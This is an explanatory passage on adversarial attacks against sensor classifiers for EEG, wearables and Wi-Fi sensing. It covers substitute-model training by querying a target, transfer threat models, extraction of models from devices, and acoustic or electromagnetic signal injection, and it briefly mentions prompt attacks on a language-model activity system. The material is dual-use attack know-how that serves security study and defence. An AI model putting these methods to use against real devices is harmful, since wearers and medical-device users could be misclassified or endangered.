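Other attackers use their queries to train a substitute model on the target's outputs. They can then use the substitute to compute any number of adversarial examples without querying the target again. This is a transfer attack, unlike refining an input on the target itself.

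A substitute model suits a sensor stream better than refining an example through repeated queries. After thousands of queries, a refined example fits one recorded window, but the next window will contain different numbers. The example is useful only if the attacker can replay the recording in place of the live signal. With a substitute, Zhang and Wu need only one gradient calculation for each new window. They also use the substitute's output in place of the true label, which an attacker watching a live signal may not know.

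An attacker can combine the two approaches, for example by using a source model to suggest changes and queries to test them. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of 29 query-based attacks on images, such combinations performed best both when the target returned scores and when it returned only labels.

### Training a substitute step by step

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute using only labels. Their target was a classifier of handwritten digits that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them on images they uploaded. MetaMind did not disclose its design or parameters. The procedure has five steps:

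1. Collect a small set of inputs of the right kind.
2. Choose a network design that suits the task.
3. Query the target for a label for each input.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
5. Make a shifted copy of every input, add the copies to the set, and return to step 3.

For each input x, step 5 computes a shifted copy, x + λ · sign(∇ₓF(x)), where F is the substitute's output for the label that the target assigned and λ is the step size. The shift is in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

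Each round doubles the number of inputs, so n starting inputs require n · 2^R labels after R rounds. The team drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad and ran six rounds, for 6,400 labels. The resulting substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, yet MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples computed on it. A substitute that started from 150 standard test images required 9,600 labels by the same formula. It reached 81.20% accuracy, and MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of its adversarial examples. The perturbation limit was large, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

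Papernot and colleagues suggest doubling the whole set only for the first r rounds, then adding k shifted copies per round. This reduces the total number of labels after R rounds to n · 2^r + k(R − r). With n = 100, r = 3 and k = 400, six rounds need 2,000 labels instead of 6,400.

Zhang and Wu adapted the procedure to EEG. Their attacker collects unlabelled epochs, as windows are usually called in EEG research, and has the target label them. The attacker trains a substitute on these epochs, shifts each epoch x to x + λ · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), where J is the loss, has the target label the new epochs, and trains the substitute again. Zhang and Wu ran two such rounds with λ = 0.5.

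Papernot's step raises the substitute's output for the current label, while Zhang and Wu's raises the loss and so pushes the epoch towards another class. With cross-entropy loss and probability outputs, the two steps go in exactly opposite directions. Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign of the step every few rounds produced a better substitute, so both directions may be useful.

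The three-number example shows how an extra query can correct the substitute. Suppose the substitute has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the target has weights (1, 2, −0.5), the pair for which transfer failed earlier. A step of 0.5 along the loss gradient moves the reading (0.2, 0.1, −0.2) to (−0.3, 0.6, −0.7). The substitute's score there is −1.55, which means "sitting", but the target's is 1.25, which means "walking". Training the substitute on the target's answer moves the substitute's weights towards the target's.

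### The EEG experiments

Zhang and Wu used the flashing-image, error-feedback and imagined-movement datasets described earlier, which cover 8, 16 and 9 people respectively. They used three convolutional networks: EEGNet, which has about 1,000 parameters; the larger DeepCNN; and ShallowCNN, a simplified version of DeepCNN.

In the gray-box test, the attacker trained a source model on the target's own training data. In the black-box test, the target was trained on data from 7 or 14 people, depending on the dataset, and the attacker had recordings from the remaining one or two. For imagined movement, the attacker had 1,152 epochs from two people. If the attacker used them all and doubled the set twice, it would need 4,608 labels in total.

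The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. Guessing would score 50% on the first two datasets and 25% on imagined movement. The gray-box columns are for models trained separately for each person. Where a cell has two numbers, these are for the other two source networks, in the order EEGNet, DeepCNN, ShallowCNN.

| Dataset and target | Gray-box: clean | Same network as source | Other networks | Black-box: clean | Same network as source | Other networks |
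|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing images, EEGNet | 79% | 25% | 30%, 65% | 72% | 42% | 55%, 56% |
| Flashing images, DeepCNN | 80% | 31% | 37%, 67% | 74% | 43% | 41%, 48% |
| Flashing images, ShallowCNN | 77% | 33% | 62%, 59% | 72% | 43% | 62%, 55% |
| Error feedback, EEGNet | 75% | 41% | 53%, 67% | 76% | 33% | 50%, 70% |
| Error feedback, DeepCNN | 71% | 50% | 57%, 65% | 75% | 40% | 36%, 71% |
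| Error feedback, ShallowCNN | 66% | 49% | 63%, 61% | 74% | 57% | 39%, 39% |
| Imagined movement, EEGNet | 67% | 23% | 48%, 36% | 56% | 23% | 26%, 30% |
| Imagined movement, DeepCNN | 53% | 38% | 51%, 36% | 52% | 45% | 44%, 44% |
| Imagined movement, ShallowCNN | 75% | 23% | 62%, 56% | 62% | 45% | 54%, 50% |

Every attack lowered accuracy, but by widely varying amounts, while random changes of the same size had little effect. On error feedback, black-box attacks computed on ShallowCNN lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 6 percentage points and DeepCNN's by only 3. An attacker with query access could detect such weak transfer by testing a few examples, then switch to another source network.

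Using the same network as the target gave the strongest attack in eight of the nine gray-box cases but only five of the nine black-box ones. The table cannot show whether the target's answers help an attacker more than training data does, because each gray-box target was trained on one person's data and each black-box target on a group's. But the black-box attacks were not clearly weaker, so a few thousand answers can apparently make up for much of the missing data.

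*Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jiang, Zhang and Wu, 2019) describes a method intended to make each query more informative. The method takes two epochs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until they lie close together on either side of the substitute's boundary. It then moves perpendicular to the line between them and sends the resulting epoch to the target. The halving uses only the substitute, so it requires no queries to the target, and the perpendicular step spreads the queries along the boundary.

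With EEGNet as both source and target on flashing images, 3,000 queries with the newer method did about as much damage as 6,200 with the older one, a reduction of just over half. This measurement is coarse because the difference is a single round of the older method, which starts from 200 epochs and makes 3,000 further queries in four rounds and 6,200 in five.

The benefit also depends on the measure of accuracy. With 400 queries, attacks from DeepCNN reduced EEGNet's raw accuracy on flashing images to 41% with the new method and 55% with the old, which Jiang and colleagues report as a 13% improvement. Balanced accuracy, which is less sensitive to the shortage of target images in this dataset, fell to 51% with the new method and 56% with the old. For attacks from EEGNet on DeepCNN, the older method did better.

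*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024), a study of copying models through queries, found that having data like the target's mattered more than any other factor, including how the attacker chose queries. An attacker who can record the same activities with the same sensor may therefore have a considerable advantage.

### What a query is for a sensor system

In these experiments, the attacker passes numbers directly to the classifier. A cloud service that accepts uploaded windows also allows this, within its rate limits and at its prices. Ilyas and colleagues mention an image service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, 6,400 labels would cost about $9, and 2.7 million would cost about $6,500. The operator can also watch for unusual traffic, and Papernot and colleagues warn that a large number of queries is easy to detect.

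A purchased device takes its input through a sensor. Its owner can walk, sit and note the output, which is enough to start training a substitute if the owner can also obtain the raw readings, perhaps from a second sensor worn beside the first. Shifted copies of these readings are harder to produce, because a person can't control their movements precisely enough to add exactly 0.5 to one reading and subtract 0.5 from the next. Jiang and colleagues accept synthetic epochs that look unlike real EEG, because the target can label any input. This is true of a classifier that accepts numbers, but not of a headset that accepts only signals from a scalp. Zhang and Wu avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker can insert a module between preprocessing and the classifier.

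Even with such a module, an attacker gets labels slowly from a device that runs in real time. The phone system of Anguita and colleagues uses 2.56-second windows, so 6,400 separate windows take about four and a half hours, and 2.7 million take 80 days. A consumer product may also show only a summary, such as a daily total, instead of a label for each window. But if the device works offline, no operator can notice the queries.

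When the device is on another person's body, the attacker usually can't choose its inputs or see its outputs. Any query would have to alter the victim's own signal, so it would already be an attempted attack. The attacker may be able to see a wheelchair turn the wrong way, but not an error in a private activity log. For hospital equipment, even knowledge of the model may be limited to staff. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) tested a physical attack on a heart-signal classifier with full knowledge of the model, and the attack added only three to five false abnormal heartbeats. The paper concludes that malicious hospital personnel are the most likely attackers, because only they could be expected to have confidential information about the classifier.

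### Buying the same product

Zhang and Wu justify query access by supposing that the attacker "bought such a system". Wu and colleagues repeat the example and call the black-box case the most realistic. Sah and Ghasemzadeh also let their attacker query the target, although their wearable experiments never use queries.

Owning a copy of the product gives the attacker query access to the victim's model only if both units run the same model. Zhang and Wu assume this in their experiment, since they query and attack the same network. The assumption suits a product with one fixed model for all customers, if both units have the same software version.

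Querying a purchased headset does not give the attacker access to the victim's model if the product adapts to its wearer, and EEG developers have good reason to personalize their products. In classifying EEG responses to flashing images, EEGNet's balanced accuracy was 79% when it was trained on the same person's data and 63% when it was trained only on other people's. Zhang and Wu tested the black-box attack only on models trained on a group of people, because training a separate model for each person would have taken too long. Their results therefore do not show that someone who buys a headset can attack another customer's personalized one.

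In that situation, the purchased copy is part of the source system, and the attacker has made no queries to the target. The attacker can still use the copy to learn the output labels and the settings that all units share. Attacks developed on the copy will probably transfer well if personalization adjusts only the last layer of a shared network, but they may not if it retrains the whole network. A direct test would be to query a model adapted to one person and attack a model adapted to another.

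### Extracting the model from the device

An owner may also be able to copy the model out of the device, which gives white-box access to it. The evidence for this is strongest for phone apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models and 66% of those that did were still open to extraction, so the models in about 80% of the apps were exposed. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), which assumes an attacker with physical access to the phone, concludes that white-box attacks are a real threat to models stored on devices.

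An attacker's success in extracting a model from an app depends on the method. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a large study in which extraction from app packages succeeded for 48.81% of models. Methods that read a running app's memory or measure side effects such as power use worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. The review also covers DeMistify, a tool that reuses an app's model by running the relevant parts of the app, which worked on 1,250 of 1,511 apps. An attacker with such a tool can bypass the sensor and send inputs directly to the model, even without understanding the model's parameters.

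Models built into a phone's operating system are harder to reach. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) reports that Apple devices contain hundreds of them in an undocumented format, and that extracting them automatically requires firmware images or a jailbroken device (one whose owner has removed Apple's restrictions).

The evidence for wearables is less direct and comes from small processors of the kind they might use. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) recovered a network from an ARM Cortex-M3 processor by measuring its electromagnetic emissions, but the network had only 16 neurons in its three hidden layers. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) recovered parameters from popular microcontrollers by measuring power use and timing. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights through power measurements is harder than people think. None of these papers shows that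 an attacker can routinely extract the model from a commercial watch or headset.

A manufacturer can keep a model's parameters in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor, but Suya and colleagues point out that an attacker who owns the hardware could still query the model without limit. If the attacker manages to extract the model through these queries and every unit runs the same model, the attacker also has white-box access to the victim's model. If the units are personalized, the attacker has white-box access only to a related model and must still rely on transfer.

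Manufacturers should therefore test against white-box attacks, but these tests can mislead if the gradients don't guide the attack toward inputs that fool the model. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) reports that its EEG network averaged 99.97% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 88.21% on clean signals. An attack should not normally raise accuracy, so this one may have changed the signals in the wrong direction. A query attack that uses only the target's outputs would help to check this, but the paper leaves black-box and transfer attacks to future work.

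## The source system and the target system

A transfer attack involves a source system, which the attacker controls, and a target system, which someone else runs. The attacker may start from a purchased unit, an extracted model or public recordings. Sah and Ghasemzadeh built their threat model for wearable sensors around this pair, then ran experiments in which the two systems differ in the algorithm, the people wearing the sensors, the sensor position or the whole dataset. The attacker in those experiments has more information about the target than the threat model allows, but does not query the target, although the threat model permits it.

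### The threat model

Bob, the attacker, has full access to the source system S₁, which consists of a model M₁ and the dataset D₁ used to train it, so he can read M₁'s parameters and compute its gradients. Alice runs the target system S₂, which has a model M₂ trained on a dataset D₂. Bob can only submit inputs to the target and see the predicted class, without confidence scores. Sah and Ghasemzadeh set no limit on the number of inputs he can submit.

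Bob knows nothing about the target's training data, learning algorithm or hyperparameters. D₁ is public, and Alice may have used it or a private dataset. The two models may have the same design or different ones. Bob wants M₂ to misclassify its inputs, either into any wrong class or into one he chose in advance.

In direct transfer, Bob computes adversarial examples using M₁ and D₁ and gives them to M₂. He can also train a substitute model on the target's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did with MetaMind, and compute the examples on the substitute.

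In the 2020 preprint, Sah and Ghasemzadeh give two reasons for the restrictions on Bob. The first is that if he could compute examples on the target itself, there would be no transfer to study. The second is that real attackers rarely have complete access to a target and must learn or guess its details. The second is a good reason to withhold the target's parameters, but an attacker who learns and guesses will usually know something about its other details.

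To submit a window directly to the classifier as a permitted query, Bob must know how many numbers the window should contain and in what order. He then gradually learns from the answers which activities the target can recognize.

### Four transfer scenarios

Most earlier research on transfer examined differences between models. In a summary of the preprint, Sah argues that explaining transfer also requires examining the models' datasets. The study therefore defines four transfer scenarios, three of which change the data.

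In transfer between algorithms, the source and target systems use different algorithms but are trained on the same data. Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained six classifiers on each dataset: a support vector machine, a random forest, a decision tree, logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which labels an input by its most similar training examples) and a small neural network. The neural network was the source in the main tests. They trained all six on the same 45 summary features because they considered raw windows unsuitable for such different algorithms.

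In transfer across people, the source system is trained on data from one group of volunteers and the target system on data from the others. The researchers randomly divided the UCI volunteers into two groups of 15, the MHEALTH volunteers into two groups of five, and the seven Daily Log participants into three for the source and four for the target. Sah describes an earlier test that instead split the MHEALTH volunteers into even-numbered and odd-numbered groups.

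Transfer across sensor positions uses recordings from different parts of the body. The study tested attacks from chest to left ankle, from right wrist to chest, and from left ankle to right wrist. These are three of the six possible directions, and Sah describes a test of a fourth, from chest to right wrist. A result in one direction may not hold in reverse, as Szegedy and colleagues found with their digit classifiers.

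In transfer between datasets, the source and target models are trained on separate collections of recordings, with different people, devices and processing. This represents an attacker who has one manufacturer's system and wants to fool another's. Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested transfer from UCI to MHEALTH, from Daily Log to UCI, and from MHEALTH to Daily Log. Their definition covers models with the same or different designs, but they tested only pairs with the same design.

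In every scenario except transfer between algorithms, the source and target were convolutional networks that took windows of raw sensor data as input. Each had two convolutional layers, with 100 and 50 filters, followed by a pooling layer, a layer of 64 neurons and an output for each activity. Both used the same training settings.

### The datasets and their matched conditions

Volunteers recorded accelerometer readings for all three datasets, but under very different conditions. The details below come from UCI, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MHEALTH* (2014), the University of Mannheim's *dataset daily log*, and Sah and Ghasemzadeh.

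| | UCI | MHEALTH | Daily Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30, aged 19–48 | 10, of varied profiles | 7 men, average age 23 |
| Sensor position | Waist | Chest, right wrist and left ankle | Chosen by the participant |
| Recording device | Samsung Galaxy S II phone | Shimmer2 wearable sensors | Phone |
| Setting | Laboratory | Outside the laboratory, set exercises | Daily routine, unsupervised |
| Activities | 6 | 12, of which the study used 11 | 6 |
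| Noise filtering | Yes | Yes | No |
| Windows | 10,299 | 5,133 | 16,434 |

MHEALTH volunteers did most activities for one minute and repeated the rest, such as bending forward at the waist, 20 times. A minute of walking produces about 45 windows when they overlap by half, so a model trained on these recordings has very little data on how each person walks. Sah and Ghasemzadeh list a phone and a watch as the devices for Daily Log, but according to the University of Mannheim, the phone recorded the sensor data and the men used the watch to label their activities.

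The researchers matched four conditions across these datasets. All the accelerometers took 50 readings a second. Every window had 128 time steps, or 2.56 seconds, because a network needs inputs of a fixed size. The researchers scaled all values to between −1 and 1. All three datasets include walking, sitting, standing and climbing stairs, which made targeted attacks possible between datasets, because the target must have the label the attacker chooses. The researchers allowed the other labels to differ, partly to see how well transfer would generalize.

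They also made the classes more even by dropping MHEALTH's small class of jumping exercises and selecting equal numbers of windows for each Daily Log activity. Class balance can affect transfer. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) found in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* that image classifiers trained with few examples of one class were easy to fool on images from that class. It was much harder to get images from the common class misclassified as the rare one. A tracker trained on ordinary days, with many hours of sitting and little stair climbing, might show similar differences.

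Scaling gives the datasets the same numerical range, but the same scaled value can represent different physical amounts in each. The scaler maps the smallest value in the data to −1 and the largest to 1. Suppose acceleration runs from −20 to 20 m/s² in the source's data and from −40 to 40 m/s² in the target's, and the researchers scale each dataset separately. A perturbation of 0.1 then represents 2 m/s² for the source but 4 m/s² for the target. An attacker who physically added the computed 2 m/s² would change the target's scaled input by only 0.05. If the attacker passes scaled numbers straight to the target, as in the experiments, the target's input changes by the full 0.1. This is reasonable only for an attacker who can insert numbers after the target's own scaling step, or who knows the target's range and can adjust for it.

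### Stated and effective knowledge

Under the stated threat model, the attacker has the same minimal knowledge in every scenario, but in the experiments the attacker's advantages vary with what the source and target systems share.

| Scenario | Stated knowledge of the target | What source and target share in the experiment | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between algorithms | No knowledge of data, algorithm or settings | Training data, 45 features, activity labels | Algorithm, its settings and the trained parameters |
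| Across people | No knowledge of data, algorithm or settings | Network design, hyperparameters, recording device, processing, activity labels | Volunteers and trained parameters |
| Across sensor positions | No knowledge of data, algorithm or settings | Network design, hyperparameters, volunteers, type of sensor, activity labels | Sensor position and trained parameters |
| Between datasets | No knowledge of data, algorithm or settings | Network design, hyperparameters, at least four activity labels | Recordings, people, devices, processing and trained parameters |

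The source and target systems have the same sampling rate, window length and numerical range in all four scenarios. Their windows also start at the same points, because the experiments give the target complete windows instead of a continuous stream. The reported attacks use direct transfer, without using queries to compute or improve an example. The experiments run the target only to count how many examples fool it.

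The attacker's stated and effective knowledge conflict most clearly in transfer between algorithms. In the preprint, Sah and Ghasemzadeh write that the attacker has complete access to "the common dataset used to train all classifiers", but the same threat model says the attacker knows nothing about the target's training data. Both statements can be true if the attacker happens to download the dataset used to train the target without knowing that it was used. Zhang and Wu would call this a gray-box attacker.

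In transfer across people, the attacker's data differs from the target's, but the algorithm and input format are the same. This corresponds to the knowledge tuple (D̂, X, f, ŵ), which Biggio and Roli call a gray-box attack with surrogate data. Sah and Ghasemzadeh confirm in the preprint that the sensor and the processing stay the same when the people change.

Transfer across sensor positions gives the attacker a less obvious advantage. The three MHEALTH sensors recorded the same ten volunteers during the same sessions, and each row of the files in the UCI Machine Learning Repository holds their simultaneous readings. A chest model used to attack an ankle model has therefore been trained on the same steps by the same people as its target. An attacker would have needed to put chest sensors on the manufacturer's own volunteers to gain this advantage over a commercial ankle tracker. A real attacker's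 training data would more likely come from different people as well as a different sensor position.

Black-box attackers also have the target's training data in experiments on other systems. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested transfer attacks on Wi-Fi sensing using source and target models of different designs trained on the same dataset. Even with the shared data, almost no attack transferred when the perturbation was 40 decibels weaker than the signal. When it was 5 decibels weaker, or about a third of the signal's power, average success on two activity datasets was only 14.5% and 22.1%.

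The label "cross-dataset" is also sometimes used when the source and target share training data. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested attacks on classifiers that distinguish real faces from computer-altered ones. All five detectors, including those used as sources, were trained on the same dataset. The cross-dataset cases are meant to represent an attacker and a defender with different data, but the second dataset supplied only test images. The strongest attack succeeded about two thirds of the time in these cases. Serrano and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution, but every source model in these tests had learned from the defender's training set. Using new test images shows only whether an attack works on unfamiliar inputs. The dataset scenario in the wearable study, by comparison, does change the training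 data.

### The case for changing one factor at a time

Holding most conditions fixed makes the cause of a result easier to find. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on a network trained on the same people as the source, but 40% of the time on a network with a different design, trained on other people, at another sampling rate. It would be unclear which of the three changes protected the target. If only the people changed, the experiment could estimate how much differences between people matter. Using the same network design for source and target is therefore sensible in such an experiment, even though the attacker is not supposed to know the target's design.

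The source and target systems can realistically share conditions. For example, a developer may train a published network design on a public benchmark, and an attacker may independently do the same. The scenario with different people resembles an attack from one personalized tracker on another of the same make, although each model in the experiments is trained on a group of three to 15 people instead of being adapted to one person.

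The design isolates a single difference better in some tests than in others. In the UCI dataset, everyone wore the phone at the waist, so splitting the volunteers into groups changes little except the people. In Daily Log, each man chose where to carry the phone and followed his own routine, so splitting the seven men into groups of three and four may also change the sensor positions and surroundings. Transfer between datasets changes too many conditions at once to show which one matters.

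The tests also lack a control in which source and target are separate networks trained on the same data. Training starts from random values, so two such networks usually end up with different parameters, and some examples computed on one will fail on the other. Sah and Ghasemzadeh instead report results on the source model itself, where the attack can follow the exact gradients. Suppose the examples fool the source 98% of the time, a second network trained on the same people 80% of the time, and a network trained on other people 75% of the time. Changing people then accounts for only five of the 23 percentage points between 98% and 75%. Without the 80% figure, a reader could attribute the whole drop to changing people.

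Results from different transfer scenarios are hard to compare when the inputs also differ. In the journal version, Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that similarity between datasets is the main reason for transfer, citing untargeted attacks that transferred well between algorithms on the same dataset but much less well between datasets with the same algorithm. However, the attacks between algorithms altered 45 summary features, while the attacks between datasets altered 384 raw readings, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the features. The conclusion may still be correct, but testing it would require the same kind of input in both scenarios.

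### Attackers who face several differences

A real attacker's source model will often differ from the target in both data and design. Alecci and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to test large companies' models through public interfaces, because they had to train a source model without knowing the companies' data, class balance or architecture. Their framework has eight cases, one for each combination of matching or different data source, architecture and class balance. It has no separate categories for people or sensor position, which are unnecessary for an image dataset.

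In the wearable study's algorithm scenario, the source and target systems share a data source but have different architectures. In the dataset scenario, the reverse is true. None of the study's four scenarios covers an attacker whose data and architecture both differ from the target's, although the stated threat model allows for one.

Alecci and colleagues tested the combinations on pictures collected separately from Google and Bing for three tasks, such as distinguishing cats from dogs. They trained 72 models with three architectures and four levels of class balance, then ran about 13,000 tests. Attacks generally worked much better when source and target shared an architecture, and barely worked when they did not. If wearables behave the same way, tests that give both systems the same network considerably overstate the danger of attacks across people, positions and datasets when the attacker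 has to guess the design.

Architecture may matter less for wearables, where untargeted examples often transferred well between the six algorithms, including from the neural network to classifiers that work quite differently. But those classifiers shared their training data and features, so the result does not show what happens when the data change too. The researchers could find out with a fairly small addition to the study, by training a second kind of network on each target dataset and testing the existing adversarial examples on it. For example, if changing the people lowers the attack's success rate by 10 percentage points and changing the network lowers it by 20, changing both might lower it by 30, or by much more if the attack depended on at least one of them matching the source system.

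Unlike the attacker in the stated threat model, the attacker in the experiments shares a network design or training data with the target, which probably raises the success rate, and makes no queries, which may lower it. The reported rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what Bob could achieve. A low rate suggests that attackers who use the same methods without queries and know less about the target would also struggle, but it does not show that the target would withstand a substitute trained on the target's answers to queries. A high rate shows that the tested difference between source and target was not enough to protect the target when everything else matched, but an attacker with a different network might do worse.

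Alecci and colleagues point out that, outside the white-box case, an attacker must choose a source system without knowing in advance which properties it shares with the target. Query access could help with that choice even if Bob never trained a substitute. He could send the target a few dozen recordings of known activities, taken from the chest, wrist and ankle. If it labelled only the wrist recordings correctly, he would have good reason to build his source system from wrist data.

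## Where the attacker can change the signal

A threat model has to specify the attacker's power over the signal separately from the attacker's knowledge, because one doesn't imply the other. Someone who has extracted every parameter of an activity tracker still can't fool another person's tracker without a way to alter its readings. Malware may be able to rewrite every reading on a phone even if its author has no idea which model will classify them. In Sah and Ghasemzadeh's threat model, Bob knows almost nothing about the target but has great power over its input because he can submit any window he likes.

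### Points of access

Different people can interfere at different stages between a movement and its label.

| Point of access | What the attacker changes | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical stimulus | The movement itself, or objects that reflect radio waves | The wearer, or someone in the room |
| Analog sensor | The electrical signal inside the sensor | A neighbour with a speaker or transmitter, or a parts supplier |
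| Device software | The digital readings | Malware |
| Radio link | Packets that carry readings or, in Wi-Fi sensing, the measured signal | A neighbour, or the router's owner |
| Stored window | Readings waiting to be classified | Staff or intruders at the company running the classifier |
| Computed features | Summary statistics | Someone who can modify the classifier's software |

Encryption protects only part of this chain. *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication* (2020) points out that an attacker can manipulate the signal on the wire between the sensor and the device even if the device encrypts everything it sends to the cloud. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) argues for protecting a reading from the moment it becomes digital, and presents an architecture that lets only authorized software use the sensor interface. This would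 stop malware from altering readings at the interface, but not a neighbour whose interference enters before the signal becomes digital. According to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, in *Taxonomy and challenges of out-of-band signal injection attacks and defenses*, the conversion of a physical quantity into an analog signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". A supplier could also build a weakness into the sensor. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes sensor circuits that work normally until a particular physical signal activates a hidden fault.

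A wearable sends finished readings in radio packets, so an attacker must get past the communication protocol to change them. In Wi-Fi sensing, the radio signal is itself the measurement, so anyone who can disturb it can change the data. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks on wireless sensing into those on the sensed object (such as placing a reflective tag on it), the signal source and the channel between them. Wi-Fi readings are also vulnerable after the receiver has computed them, and *SecureSense* (Yang, Zou and Xie, 2022) identifies the device's circuit board and its link to the server as the two weak points.

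Access late in the chain usually gives an attacker more precise control, and sometimes allows inputs that no change to the readings could produce. In their tests of transfer between algorithms, Sah and Ghasemzadeh alter 45 features directly. Suppose two of the features are a window's mean, 0.2, and its maximum, 0.3. With a budget of 0.1 per feature, the attacker could raise the mean to 0.3 and lower the maximum to 0.2, although no set of readings has a mean above its maximum. A classifier that fails on such an input may be safe from an attacker who can alter only the readings.

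Some newer systems describe the motion data in words and pass the description to a language model, which gives attackers more points of access. *AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who alter the sensor signal, the description or the full prompt. In its case study, prompt attacks reduced accuracy on one dataset from 92% to 53%. However, the attacked system used text to generate training data, so this result is closer to poisoning than to evasion.

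### Interfering with an analog sensor

Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, model a sensor as a series of components, such as a transducer (which turns the physical stimulus into an electrical signal), an amplifier, a filter and a digitizer. Component i turns its input signal xᵢ and some noise nᵢ into the next signal:

xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

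An attacker adds deliberate noise aᵢ at one or more of these stages. The final reading depends on the true stimulus and all the interference, a = [a₁, …, aₘ]. For example, suppose a transducer feeds an amplifier that doubles its input. Interference of 0.05 at the transducer shifts the final reading by 0.1, but the same interference after the amplifier shifts it by only 0.05. A good filter later in the chain might remove either one.

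The model breaks an attack into steps that get a signal into the sensor and steps that shape it into a useful false reading. Many known attacks need five steps or fewer, and a designer can defeat an attack by blocking any one of its steps. Yan and colleagues exclude attacks that change the measured quantity itself, such as warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer, because the sensor then reports its surroundings correctly. A threat model for a classifier can't exclude them so easily. If someone shakes a phone by hand, the phone measures its acceleration correctly, but the label "walking" would still be wrong.

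Accelerometers are a well-studied example. Many contain a tiny mass on springs, and sound can move this mass just as real acceleration does. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues found that the measured signal is the sum of the true acceleration and the effect of the sound. They tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers and found that sound could produce false fluctuating readings in 75% of them and false steady readings in 65%. They also used sound to add 3,000 false steps an hour to a Fitbit's count and to steer a toy car through the phone that controlled it.

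Trippel and colleagues assume that the attacker can't touch the victim's device or read its digital output, but can study a nearly identical one beforehand. Yan and colleagues make a similar assumption. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies of physical attacks on sensors give the attacker partial knowledge of this kind. The attacker typically judges success from indirect signs, such as an indicator light or the system's behaviour. These attacks have their own transfer problem, because interference tuned on one unit has to work on another.

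Fairly coarse control was enough for the step counter and the toy car. An adversarial example for the phone classifier would require moving each of 384 numbers up or down as computed, while the device moves with its wearer. The accelerometer results show that a neighbour can affect the signal, but not that a neighbour could deliver such a perturbation. Distance and the body also limit the attack. *Ghost Talk*, a study of electromagnetic interference with sensors, affected implantable heart devices from 1 to 2 metres away in open air. The range fell to about 5 centimetres when the devices were in salt water, which approximates the human body better.

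### The feasible set

The feasible set is the set of perturbations an attacker can actually produce. For a window x, it can be written as

F(x) = {δ : δ = B ∘ p(u), u ∈ U}

U is the set of actions available to the attacker, such as playing any sound up to a certain loudness. The function p gives the change in the readings caused by an action u. The mask B has a 1 for each number the attacker can change and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. In a live attack, each action can depend only on what the attacker has observed so far.

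The perturbation budget limits how large a change the evaluator will count as an attack, whereas the feasible set contains the changes that are possible. Digital tests usually let the attacker make any change within the budget.

The three-number classifier from earlier shows how much it matters where the attacker can change the signal. It computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. The reading (0.2, 0.1, −0.2) scores 0.2, which means "walking". Each attacker below knows every weight and has a budget of 0.1.

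| What the attacker can change | Best perturbation | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each number separately | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | −0.15 | Sitting |
| Only the first number | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0 | Sitting, just |
| Only the second number | (0, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 | Walking |
| Only the third number | (0, 0, −0.1) | 0.15 | Walking |
| All three, by the same amount | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.05 | Walking |

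The last attacker can change all three numbers but still fails, because the second weight has the opposite sign to the others and cancels part of the effect. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that attacks on real Wi-Fi classifiers were similarly less effective when the perturbations had to be consistent with the physics of radio.

Timing also restricts the feasible set. An attacker with access to a stored window can read all 2.56 seconds of it before choosing the first change. During a live attack, the attacker must choose each change before the later readings exist, and may not know when the window starts. The attacker also can't correct an earlier change that turned out to be unhelpful.

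### Controlling one device out of three

Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, studied an attacker who can read and alter only one of a person's sensors. Their target classifies the 12 MHEALTH activities using all three of the dataset's devices. At each time step it receives 23 numbers: nine from the ankle, nine from the wrist and five from the chest. The attacker controls the ankle device, so the mask B has nine ones and 14 zeros. The altered signal is

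x′ₜ = xₜ + B ∘ G(B ∘ x₀:ₜ)

where x₀:ₜ contains the readings up to time t, and G is a neural network that generates the perturbation. The attacker trains G to make the target output a chosen activity. B appears twice because the attacker can neither see nor change the other two devices.

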